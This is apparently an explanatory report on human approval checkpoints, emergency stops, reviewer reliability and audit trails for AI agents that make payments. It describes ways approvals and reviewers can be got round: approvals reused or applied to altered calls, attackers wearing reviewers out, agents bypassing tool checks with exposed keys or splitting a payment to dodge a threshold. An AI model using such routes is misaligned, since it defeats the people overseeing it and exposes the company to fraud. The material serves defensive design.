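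An approval that arrives in time may still be out of date when the harness uses it. Suppose the reviewer approves the 62,000 euro payment on Friday evening, a colleague pays the supplier by hand on Saturday, and the harness resumes on Monday. LangChain advises developers to check external facts again after a long pause, before the side effect. Here the harness would check that the invoice is still unpaid and that the supplier's account has not changed. It should also confirm that the agent still has permission to pay. If withdrawing that permission must take effect immediately, LangChain places the check at the point where the side effect commits, because the permission could change after an earlier check.

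An expiry time on approvals helps protect against changes that nobody thought to check for. With a limit of 24 hours, Friday's approval would be void by Monday, and the reviewer would have to look at the invoice again. But a very short limit is a nuisance, because the same reviewer gets another request each time an approval expires.

Many companies already record approvals in a purchasing system. If the agent's task waits for a decision made there, LangChain recommends treating the signal to resume only as a sign that the operator has returned. The harness should then read the decision from the purchasing system and pause again if it is still pending. Otherwise, the same approval is recorded in two places, and the records may differ.

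### Tying the approval to one payment

The Machine Learning Mastery tutorial stores the reviewer's decision as a single value, `approved = True`, beside the draft of an email. The sending step checks this value and then sends the task's current draft. The approval is not tied to the text the reviewer read, so a draft changed after approval would still be sent, although nothing changes it in the demonstration.

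Suppose the invoice company works this way and sends approved payments to the bank each day at noon. At 10:00 the reviewer approves a payment of 62,000 euros to the machinery supplier. At 11:30 an email arrives with a corrected invoice for 68,000 euros, and the agent updates the amount in the task. At noon the payment step reads `approved = True` and pays 68,000 euros. The audit trail now shows the reviewer's approval for an amount they never saw. The correction may be genuine, but a fraudulent one would have been paid in the same way.

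The remedy is to approve one exact tool call. When the reviewer agrees, the harness computes a hash of the call, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes, and stores it with the approval. Just before the payment it computes the hash again from the call that is about to run:

```
# when the reviewer approves
approval = sign(hash(tool, payee, account, amount, currency, invoice_no),
                reviewer, expiry_time, approval_id)

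# immediately before the payment
refuse unless the signature is valid
refuse unless hash(current call) == approval.hash
refuse if the expiry time has passed
refuse unless mark_as_used(approval_id)      # succeeds only once
bank.pay(call, reference = approval_id)
```

If the amount is 68,000 euros instead of 62,000, the two hashes differ, so the harness refuses the payment and sends the reviewer a new request with the new amount. The hash also has to include the recipient's account, because a check on the amount alone would not catch a theft that sends 62,000 euros to a different account. A matching hash proves that the payment agrees with some approval, but anyone can compute a hash, so the harness also needs the signature to prove that the approval came from the reviewer's system. The agent must therefore have no access to the signing key.

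*0x10 C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a chapter of the AI security standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, contains these requirements and also requires that the reviewer see the complete details of the action, including recipient and amount, in a standard form with nothing cut off. The harness can generate that display directly from the tool call. If the agent writes the summary, the reviewer may approve an accurate-sounding description while the hash covers a different payment. A standard form also prevents needless refusals, since "62.000,00" and "62000.00" are the same amount but produce different hashes.

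Checking that the details match does not stop an approval from being used twice. If the agent retries after a network error, the repeated call has the same payee, account and amount, so its hash matches, and the supplier is paid twice and receives 124,000 euros. An approval should therefore work only once. The harness marks the approval as used before calling the bank. If the server then fails before the payment goes out, the company has a used approval and an unpaid invoice, and it can ask the bank whether a payment with that reference exists before requesting approval again. If the harness called the bank first, a failure could leave the approval valid after the money had gone.

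Jing's system gained both protections only after tests showed that it needed them. The first version compared the agent's stated intention with the approval but did not check the file about to run, so the file could be replaced after approval. Once the system also checked the file just before running it, it blocked 28 of 31 attacks on approved actions and on approvals, up from 19. A later version still accepted an approval more than once. This fault looked like one more approved action in the ordinary results, and Jing found it only by deliberately reusing an approval. The figures do not carry over to payments, because the tests involved commands and files on one Windows computer and Jing designed the attacks. However, the same two mistakes are easy to make in a payment system.

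### Why an instruction to ask first is not enough

If a company replaces this mechanism with an instruction to the agent, such as "Always ask before paying more than 50,000 euros," the payment tool will accept a call for 62,000 euros whether or not the agent has asked. On most days the result might look the same, because the agent would ask and an employee would answer. But Jing instructed language models from three companies to require explicit approval before dangerous actions, and found that they still permitted most of the dangerous operations in the test.

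An instruction influences what the model writes next, as do the emails and invoices the agent reads. The model may misjudge whether an action falls under the instruction, or mistake an ambiguous sentence from the user for consent. At a real checkpoint, the model's judgment doesn't affect whether a payment goes through. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a system for running agents, uses both methods. It puts rules into the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow them, but it also intercepts each tool call. If a call needs an approval and has none, the software rejects it and returns the reason to the agent. The instructions are still useful because an agent that has the rules can take them into account when planning, and so sends the reviewer fewer requests for payments the company would never allow.

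Moving the check outside the model works only if the agent has no other way to perform the action. If the agent can also run commands on the server, and the key for the bank's payment service is in a file there, it can make a payment without calling the payment tool. The company should give that key only to the component that checks approvals. That component should accept a decision only if it comes from the reviewer's own login, not if the agent reports that somebody agreed.

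### The time that interception costs

Checking every tool call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report timings for their tool Aegis, which examines each call before it runs and returns allow, block or pending, meaning that a reviewer has to decide. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls delayed by at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99% by at most 23.1. These figures include the network trip to the policy service. A language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so no user would notice the delay. If each of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices needs five tool calls, the checks add roughly a minute and a half a month.

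Other tools vary widely in speed, but all are fast compared with the model. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a system that also produces a signed record. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that 99% of checks with Microsoft's toolkit take under 0.1 milliseconds. Each tool's developers supplied its figure, and the figures cover different amounts of work, so they are a poor basis for choosing between products.

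Timings from a new installation may not hold as the log grows. Jing's software searched its own log for the matching approval, and with 50,000 entries it took 164 milliseconds to find one it had just issued. Reading the log backwards from the newest entry reduced that to under a millisecond. Even 164 milliseconds is negligible compared with the hours a request may wait for a person.

### Emergency stops

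An emergency stop halts an agent, or all of a company's agents, mid-task. Unlike a checkpoint, it takes effect only when a person or monitoring software detects a problem and triggers it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release, including the ability to halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, which is connected to every research workload that runs a model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains how the halt works. Monitoring software sends the suspect job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job may still run and refuses the request. A cache of earlier permissions can delay the halt by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI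 is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room itself fails, the servers refuse requests until it is working again, and a checkpoint needs to refuse by default in the same way.

The 35 seconds start at the order to stop, which may come late or not at all. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as one reason for OpenAI to revise its procedures. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a warning about it is false. That is a sensible default for research, but half an hour is a long time to let an agent with access to a bank account keep running.

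Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate arrangements for the models it sells. A deployer still needs its own way to stop actions, because blocking a model's output does not recall a tool call that has already been sent. A payment that the bank has accepted will go through, and a delivered email stays in the recipient's inbox. For actions that can be at least partly repaired, the OWASP chapter recommends that the organisation define and test compensating actions in advance, such as reversing a ledger entry.

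The invoice company's stop should therefore halt the model, block the key to the payment service, and empty the queue of approved payments waiting for noon. It also has to apply to tasks in saved state, which are not running but would resume as soon as a reviewer answered. Before restarting the agents, the company should cancel all approvals given before the stop, because the reviewers did not yet know that anything was wrong.

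## What human reviewers catch and miss

The harness can hold the machinery supplier's payment over a weekend and then release exactly what the reviewer approved, but it cannot ensure that the reviewer notices a wrong bank account. When the invoice company set its thresholds, it assumed that its reviewer catches half of the harmful payments. In experiments published in 2026, people caught between 14% and 60% of problems, depending on what they had to review and how often something was wrong. None of the experiments took place in a finance department, so the company's figure of one half is still a guess.

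### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment is Anthropic's, from August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but the vendor did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

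The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode, which decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
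| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human reviewers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Together, the two checks stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If reviewers had caught these missed commands at the same rate as the others, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot too, although with so few cases the true catch rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

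The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests that are nearly all harmless. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

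The experiment has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer guarding a real customer database might read more carefully, or less carefully when close to a deadline. Every planted action was a coding command, and a finance employee checking an unfamiliar bank account would draw on different knowledge. The article also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, and a check that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that 11% of the commands would still have gone through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about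 resisting planted instructions.

Even so, the figures are a reason to recalculate which invoices the company should review. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a review pays for itself only above about 22,000 euros, up from 6,000, and at 5% only above 60,000. An 80,000-euro invoice is worth reviewing at either rate, because a review costs only 3 euros. The case for having a person check what a classifier has cleared is much weaker. If a payment classifier performed as well as this one and left people as little to find, reviewing the payments it had cleared would pay for itself only above about 530,000 euros.

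### What approval rates reveal

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, though even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one request in a thousand were harmful. How users avoid the prompts is more informative. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. A company that counts only its reviewers' decisions would miss these cases, because no one reviewed the actions.

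Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval had the higher rate at every level of severity.

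This comparison complements the experiment because the users were doing their own work and the damage was real. But it is weaker in that the users chose their own mode. People may keep manual approval on because their work is riskier, which alone could produce a gap in the same direction. The percentages also describe only sessions that had already looked suspicious, so they don't measure the chance of harm in an ordinary session.

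Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they still supervise it. The reasons for interrupting listed in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* only partly support that interpretation. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users were mostly trying to get the work done. Their interruptions may prevent some harm, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure what share of harmful actions users catch.

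The Decoder also reports that human involvement falls as tasks get harder. Some form of oversight accompanied 87% of tool calls in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

### Asking about plans instead of steps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, probably in part because a plan explains its purpose in ordinary language and arrives while it is still easy to change course. An individual request interrupts the user, often with a command whose effect is hard to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

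Reviewers also can't see some harms by looking at any single request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may lie outside the request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a sequence in which an agent reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Similarly, an agent that handles accounts might change a supplier's bank details on Tuesday and pay the supplier on Thursday. The payment request would look ordinary unless the reviewer also saw Tuesday's change.

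This suggests that a company should ask reviewers about whole pieces of work where it can. But the 39% figure does not prove that reviewers would catch more harm that way, because Anthropic planted no dangerous plans.

Approving a plan carries its own risk, because the agent may not follow it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put much of their effort into drafting plans with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it ran, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Afterwards, several judged the result by the plan, as though the agent must have followed it.

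The invoice company can avoid that mistake by making the plan exact. Each Monday the agent could list the week's payments by payee, account and amount, marking every account that has changed since the last payment. The reviewer would approve the list, and before sending each payment the harness would check it against its entry, using the same kind of hash that ties an approval to a single call. If the reviewer approved only a plan to "pay this week's approved suppliers", the agent would be free to choose the accounts.

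### Everyday errands and finished code

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people with no software background on more familiar actions. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks participants had set, and 7 went beyond them. The screen described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

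One group of 34 people had to approve or reject every action. They approved 40.3% of the overreach and 94.1% of the necessary actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Only 7 of the 34 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 12 allowed the assistant to delete an old timesheet permanently, and 30 allowed it to call the airport to confirm the flight. The call counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it, though many people would find it helpful. The 40.3% therefore reflects both inattention and honest disagreement about what the assistant was allowed to do.

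Yan's participants had a catch rate of 60%, far above the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, answered 18 requests instead of dozens, and saw a questionable action in more than a third of requests, which gave them a reason to keep looking. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences helped most, but they do show that a catch rate depends on how the work is arranged, so the rate from one checkpoint cannot be applied to another.

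Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would make people more attentive. For a second group of 44, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for people to review. This group stopped 53.9% of the overreach, so the shorter list gave no visible benefit. The exercise took about eleven minutes, which was perhaps too short for fatigue to matter.

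A reviewer can also work hard and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and repaired 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%).

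In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did some checking beyond what the study required, so carelessness was not the main problem. Often they did the wrong kind of checking. In the billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to check its own work would expose this. A programmer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance was not zero. In five cases, programmers produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it.

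In 79% of the misses, the programmer had rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they took was a better guide than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they repaired and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Skill in Python was associated with better results, but experience with AI agents was not. The programmers were reviewing finished code that they could test, so the 39% may be a generous estimate for someone who has only an approval screen.

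### Why people miss what they are asked to find

Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem, the "irony of automation," in industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. As the system improves, the operator gets less practice at the work and is less prepared for the rare case that needs them.

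An invoice reviewer mostly loses situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is going on and what it implies. An accountant who used to enter every invoice would know that the machinery supplier always bills after delivery and has used the same bank for years. If an agent enters the invoices, the accountant sees one large invoice a day without that background. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. One struggled even to change a font size, because the agent had written the code.

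Mitchell and colleagues also describe two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. An ordinary approval screen encourages both because reviewers see the agent's proposal first and are then asked to approve it. When the work is too unfamiliar to judge, people may defer to the system. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with an unknown software library, "I usually will have to trust the model."

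Vigilance fails for the simpler reason that too little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, quotes that paper's conclusion, drawn from experiments around 1950, that after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer watch a source on which very little happens. A checkpoint gives reviewers cases to examine, but if nearly all of them are harmless, reviewers are still watching for something that rarely appears.

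Dissanayake and colleagues found hints that attention lapses quickly. Programmers repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but its direction fits the decline among Anthropic's testers.

Attackers can exploit reviewers' weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. For example, a fraudster could submit forty routine invoices before a fraudulent one.

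### Which remedies anyone has tested

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to support reviewers and call for research to evaluate them. Some of these methods have been tested, with mixed results.

A better review screen may help people find errors faster without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, developed a new screen over three studies of 12 people each. It listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to its evidence. In the last study, people judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of them wrong, using the old screen or the new one. Those who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the old one. Accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the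 old. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new screen, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

With 12 participants, the study could have missed a real gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still plausible, because the screen showed a green tick for each requirement the agent had assessed as met. An invoice screen with a green tick beside "matches purchase order" would carry the same risk unless the harness, rather than the agent, had made the comparison. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer. That seems sensible, but it is based on practitioners' accounts, not on a measured improvement in what they catch.

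Yan also tested rules that people set in advance. A third group of 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. This was because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. It is not clear from the study why they were so lenient. They still reported feeling as much in control as the other groups. A company should therefore count how many of its rules allow or block an action without asking a reviewer, and should not take its reviewers' sense of control as evidence of protection.

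Telling people how they did looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results, and the share of hidden defects they repaired rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from having just learned that the study contained traps. A company could give similar feedback by planting harmless test cases and showing reviewers which ones they missed.

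Reviewers can counter anchoring by recording their own judgement first. The reviewer of the 62,000-euro invoice would use the purchase order and the supplier file to enter the expected amount and account before seeing the agent's figures. For this remedy, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into AI advice, including a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance. They also cite early evidence that users like such systems less. An experiment on advice is only indirect support for using the method at an agent's checkpoint, but a finance department has time for it if it reviews one large invoice a day, unlike a programmer with a hundred prompts.

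In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer sees all the changes together. This should help with sequences such as the changed bank account followed by the payment. It suits work that the company can hold back or undo, but in a long batch reviewers can miss one bad entry among fifty good ones. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it reflects preference as much as safety and doesn't show how well batch review works.

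Anthropic's experiment shows attention falling over a session, which suggests rotating reviewers or enforcing breaks, but it did not test whether a rest or a fresh reviewer restores attention. Rotation may also bring in reviewers who don't know the suppliers, a drawback the session figures don't measure. For the invoice company, with about 20 large invoices a month, a reviewer's knowledge is probably worth more than their freshness.

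Separating roles is the oldest remedy on the list. Mitchell and colleagues want the reviewer to be someone who does not benefit from the approval. A developer who reviews a coding agent's work does benefit, because every refusal delays the developer's own work. So does a purchasing manager who approves the invoice for a machine they are waiting for. Accountants have long separated duties, but none of the 2026 experiments compared an independent reviewer with one who wanted the work finished, so the case for separating roles rests on incentives and accounting practice.

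A company that tries any of these can monitor how long reviews take. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, review time distinguished hits from misses much better than confidence did. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Reviewers who know that the company times them can leave the screen open longer without reviewing more carefully.

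### Replacing the reviewer or redesigning the job

Anthropic concluded from its results that most routine approvals should go to a classifier. It argues that auto mode need not be perfect if it is safer than an average user clicking through prompts. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also argued against rules requiring approval of every action, saying they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has introduced automatic review on similar grounds. Gomes and McPeak, who describe the feature, write that people "stop reading carefully" after enough repeated prompts.

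The comparison depends on which human and which classifier are being compared. Anthropic's testers, at 13.6%, are a low bar, and the classifier did much worse in Yang and colleagues' tests with unstated limits. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, also found misses when they gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous prompts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with its own experiment, unless people read more carefully when requests are few and the stakes are clear. Yan's results make this plausible, but neither study tested it.

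Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": people lose the skills that supervision needs as they hand over the work, and today's agents speed up this loss by overwhelming them with requests and detail. They therefore want developers and deployers to treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and they reject the choice between a tired human and a classifier. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. They also fear a feedback loop in which companies train agents on approvals from reviewers who no longer read, and the agents may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

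The diagnosis fits the experiments on attention. The claim of lasting damage to skills is less secure, because it relies on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. The evidence gap is larger for the proposed remedies, whose effects are largely unmeasured, so a company that must decide this year has to compare them with a classifier that has been measured.

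Selective review, in which people see only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, lies between the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Microsoft as a supporter of this approach. *Oversight Has a Capacity* supports it with a model in which the benefit of asking for approval rises at first and then falls as the reviewer tires. The curve comes from a simulation that used language models in place of human judges, so it can illustrate the argument, but a company cannot use it to determine how many requests are too many.

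Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people cannot reliably correct the algorithms they oversee, and that requiring them to do so makes matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system and escape the scrutiny it deserved by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions. Green wrote about government algorithms before the current generation of agents, but a company can use an approval button in the same way. For example, a supplier may answer every question about an agent's errors by saying that a person checks each payment.

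Checkpoints can still be useful if Green is right. A reviewer who catches one in seven harmful 80,000-euro payments saves far more than the reviews cost. But Green's argument means that a company should not give an agent a power it would not otherwise have just because a reviewer is there. If the invoice company would not let its agent change suppliers' bank details unsupervised, and has no evidence that its reviewer notices false changes, it should withhold that permission and have an employee make the change after calling the supplier.

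## What the audit record must contain

Reviewers approve some harmful payments, and most payments never reach a reviewer. Anyone who has to explain a payment months later depends on what the company's software recorded at the time. The developers will already have a log, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that agents' logs mainly help developers reproduce failures. Such a log may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who could retract it.

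### Eight fields for one payment

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for every action an agent takes. Suppose the invoice company now uses two agents, one that checks invoices against purchase orders and one that makes the payments. A steel supplier sends invoice 5120, for 80,000 euros.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for invoice 5120 |
|---|---|---|
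| Intent | The tool call that the model proposed | Pay the steel supplier 80,000 euros, account ending 4417 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that the harness applied, their version and the result | Payment rules, version 7: above 50,000 euros, send to a reviewer |
| Human approval | The reviewer, the decision, the time and the request as it appeared on screen | Maria Keller approved at 14:32; a copy of the screen; her signature on this exact call |
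| Execution | The command that ran, with its exact values | Transfer request to the bank: 80,000 euros, account ending 4417 |
| Effects | The observable result | The bank accepted the transfer, reference 77120 |
| Context | The documents and tool results that the agent used, with their hashes, and the environment | Invoice, purchase order and delivery record; live system, not a test |
| Code | Versions of the agent's software, tools and add-ons | Payment agent 3.2 and bank tool 1.8, with their hashes |
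| Delegation | The agent that asked for the action, and the authority it passed on | The invoice agent asked for payment of invoice 5120, up to 80,000 euros |

Intent and execution hold the same values here, but they differ when a reviewer corrects the amount, an attacker swaps the account, or anything else changes the call after the model proposes it. Execution and effects differ when the bank rejects a transfer. The effects field should hold the bank's reply, not the agent's description of it, because an agent can misread an error message and report success.

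The hashes in the context field let an investigator check that the archived invoice is the one the agent read. The company still has to keep the invoice itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not list the language model's name and version in the code field, but the company should add them because a provider can change the model while the company's own software stays the same.

Separate fields also make the trail easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an incident in which planted instructions led an agent to take a destructive action, then looked for the safety check that had evaluated that action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned just the relevant one. The researchers chose the incident and the queries, and a mature logging product would probably do better than their plain log. Storage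 is a weak reason to leave fields out, since the full record took 512 bytes per event and the plain log took 272, although copies of screens and invoices would make the record larger.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach, which is that a particular action, taken in particular circumstances, followed or broke a rule, and that a particular person or component was responsible. The auditor must also be able to trust the record behind it. Nian and colleagues derive five conditions from these requirements, and a trail that fails any of them cannot support the whole verdict.

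| Condition | The auditor's question | A trail that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Lists a payment without the amount or account |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Omits the agent's earlier, blocked attempt |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rule? | Notes an approval without the approver |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Names the payment agent but not the agent that instructed it |
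| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Lets an administrator edit entries unnoticed |

An audit trail can list every action and still be useless, so Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability with two figures. The first is the share of relevant actions that appear in the trail, and the second is the share of necessary fields that the trail keeps for each action it lists. If the company's trail lists all 2,000 monthly payments but keeps only two of the five details needed to reconstruct each one, it scores 100% on the first and 40% on the second.

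Lifecycle coverage means recording the events around an action as well as the action itself. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the text and gets a person's approval. If the trail contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the policy. The invoice company would have the same problem if its agent proposed one payment of 80,000 euros, triggered the approval rule, and then sent two payments of 40,000. Without the first proposal, the trail would show only two payments below the threshold.

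A blank approval field is also ambiguous, because either nobody approved the payment or the recorder missed the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase as a possible solution. For small payments, the harness could write "approval not required" instead of leaving the field empty.

The framework leaves the levels required to pass up to each deployment and gives no guidance on how to choose them. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited any deployed system against all five conditions.

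### When a required field is missing

Their central result concerns rules that software can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and R the set of fields that the trail preserves about the relevant steps. An auditor can decide whether the company followed the rule only if

F ⊆ R

that is, only if every field in F is also in R. If one of them is absent from all the relevant entries, the answer is neither "complied" nor "violated" but "undecidable", however many other events the trail contains. The proof is a single step from the definitions, and Nian and colleagues themselves say that the result is not deep. It matters because the choice of fields happens long before anyone knows which payment will cause a dispute.

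Suppose the company has this rule: someone in the finance department must approve any payment above 50,000 euros, and that person must not have created the supplier's entry in the system. To check it, an auditor needs the amount, the decision, the approver and the employee who created the supplier. The supplier file names the purchasing manager as the creator. The trail for invoice 5120 looks like this:

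```
14:05   payment proposed    80,000 euros, invoice 5120
14:05   rule applied        approval needed above 50,000 euros
14:32   approved            yes
14:33   payment sent        80,000 euros, bank reference 77120
```

Either Maria Keller, who had no part in creating the supplier, or the purchasing manager may have approved the payment. The record would contain these same four lines in both cases. More detail about the agent's searches or the bank's response would not help, because it would not show who clicked "approve". After a year, the company would have made about 240 large payments and could not show that any of them had followed the rule.

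The same trail is enough for a weaker rule that requires only some approval before payment. Nian and colleagues also state the result slightly too strictly. If the trail contained a refusal followed by a payment, the company would clearly have broken its rule, whoever had refused.

OWASP's AI security standard, as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), calls for a record of the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose log did not identify the person overseeing the result. The company had installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing language-model applications, partly to meet its legal logging duties. Its developers could then diagnose errors, but the log identified only the organisation using the software. Recording the person's identity would have required changes to both the login system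 and the logging, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

A company should write its rules first and derive the audit record's fields from them, because a field added after a dispute helps only with later payments. This is harder to do for rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues leave open which of those rules software could ever check compliance with from a record.

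### The IETF draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The format requires 12 fields in every record. They identify the record, the session, the agent and its version, and give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. They also show how strongly others have verified the agent's identity and whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The last two fields link the record to the one before it, which helps expose later changes.

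The August 2026 revision adds a field that states whether a record was written before or after the action. Under the March version, a company could write every record afterwards and still conform, so the trail might not prove that any check had taken place before money moved. The recorder must now log a decision before the action if the decision is denied or passed to a person. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, it must write a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another with the result afterwards.

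The format has no required field for the approver. When an agent passes a decision to a person, the record must identify who received the request, but someone else may answer it. An optional field identifies a human who intervened or overrode the agent, preferably by a pseudonym or a role. A pseudonym is enough to check separation of duties if the company keeps the list of names behind it, but a role such as "finance department" is not. A trail could therefore conform to the draft without showing whether the company followed its approval rule.

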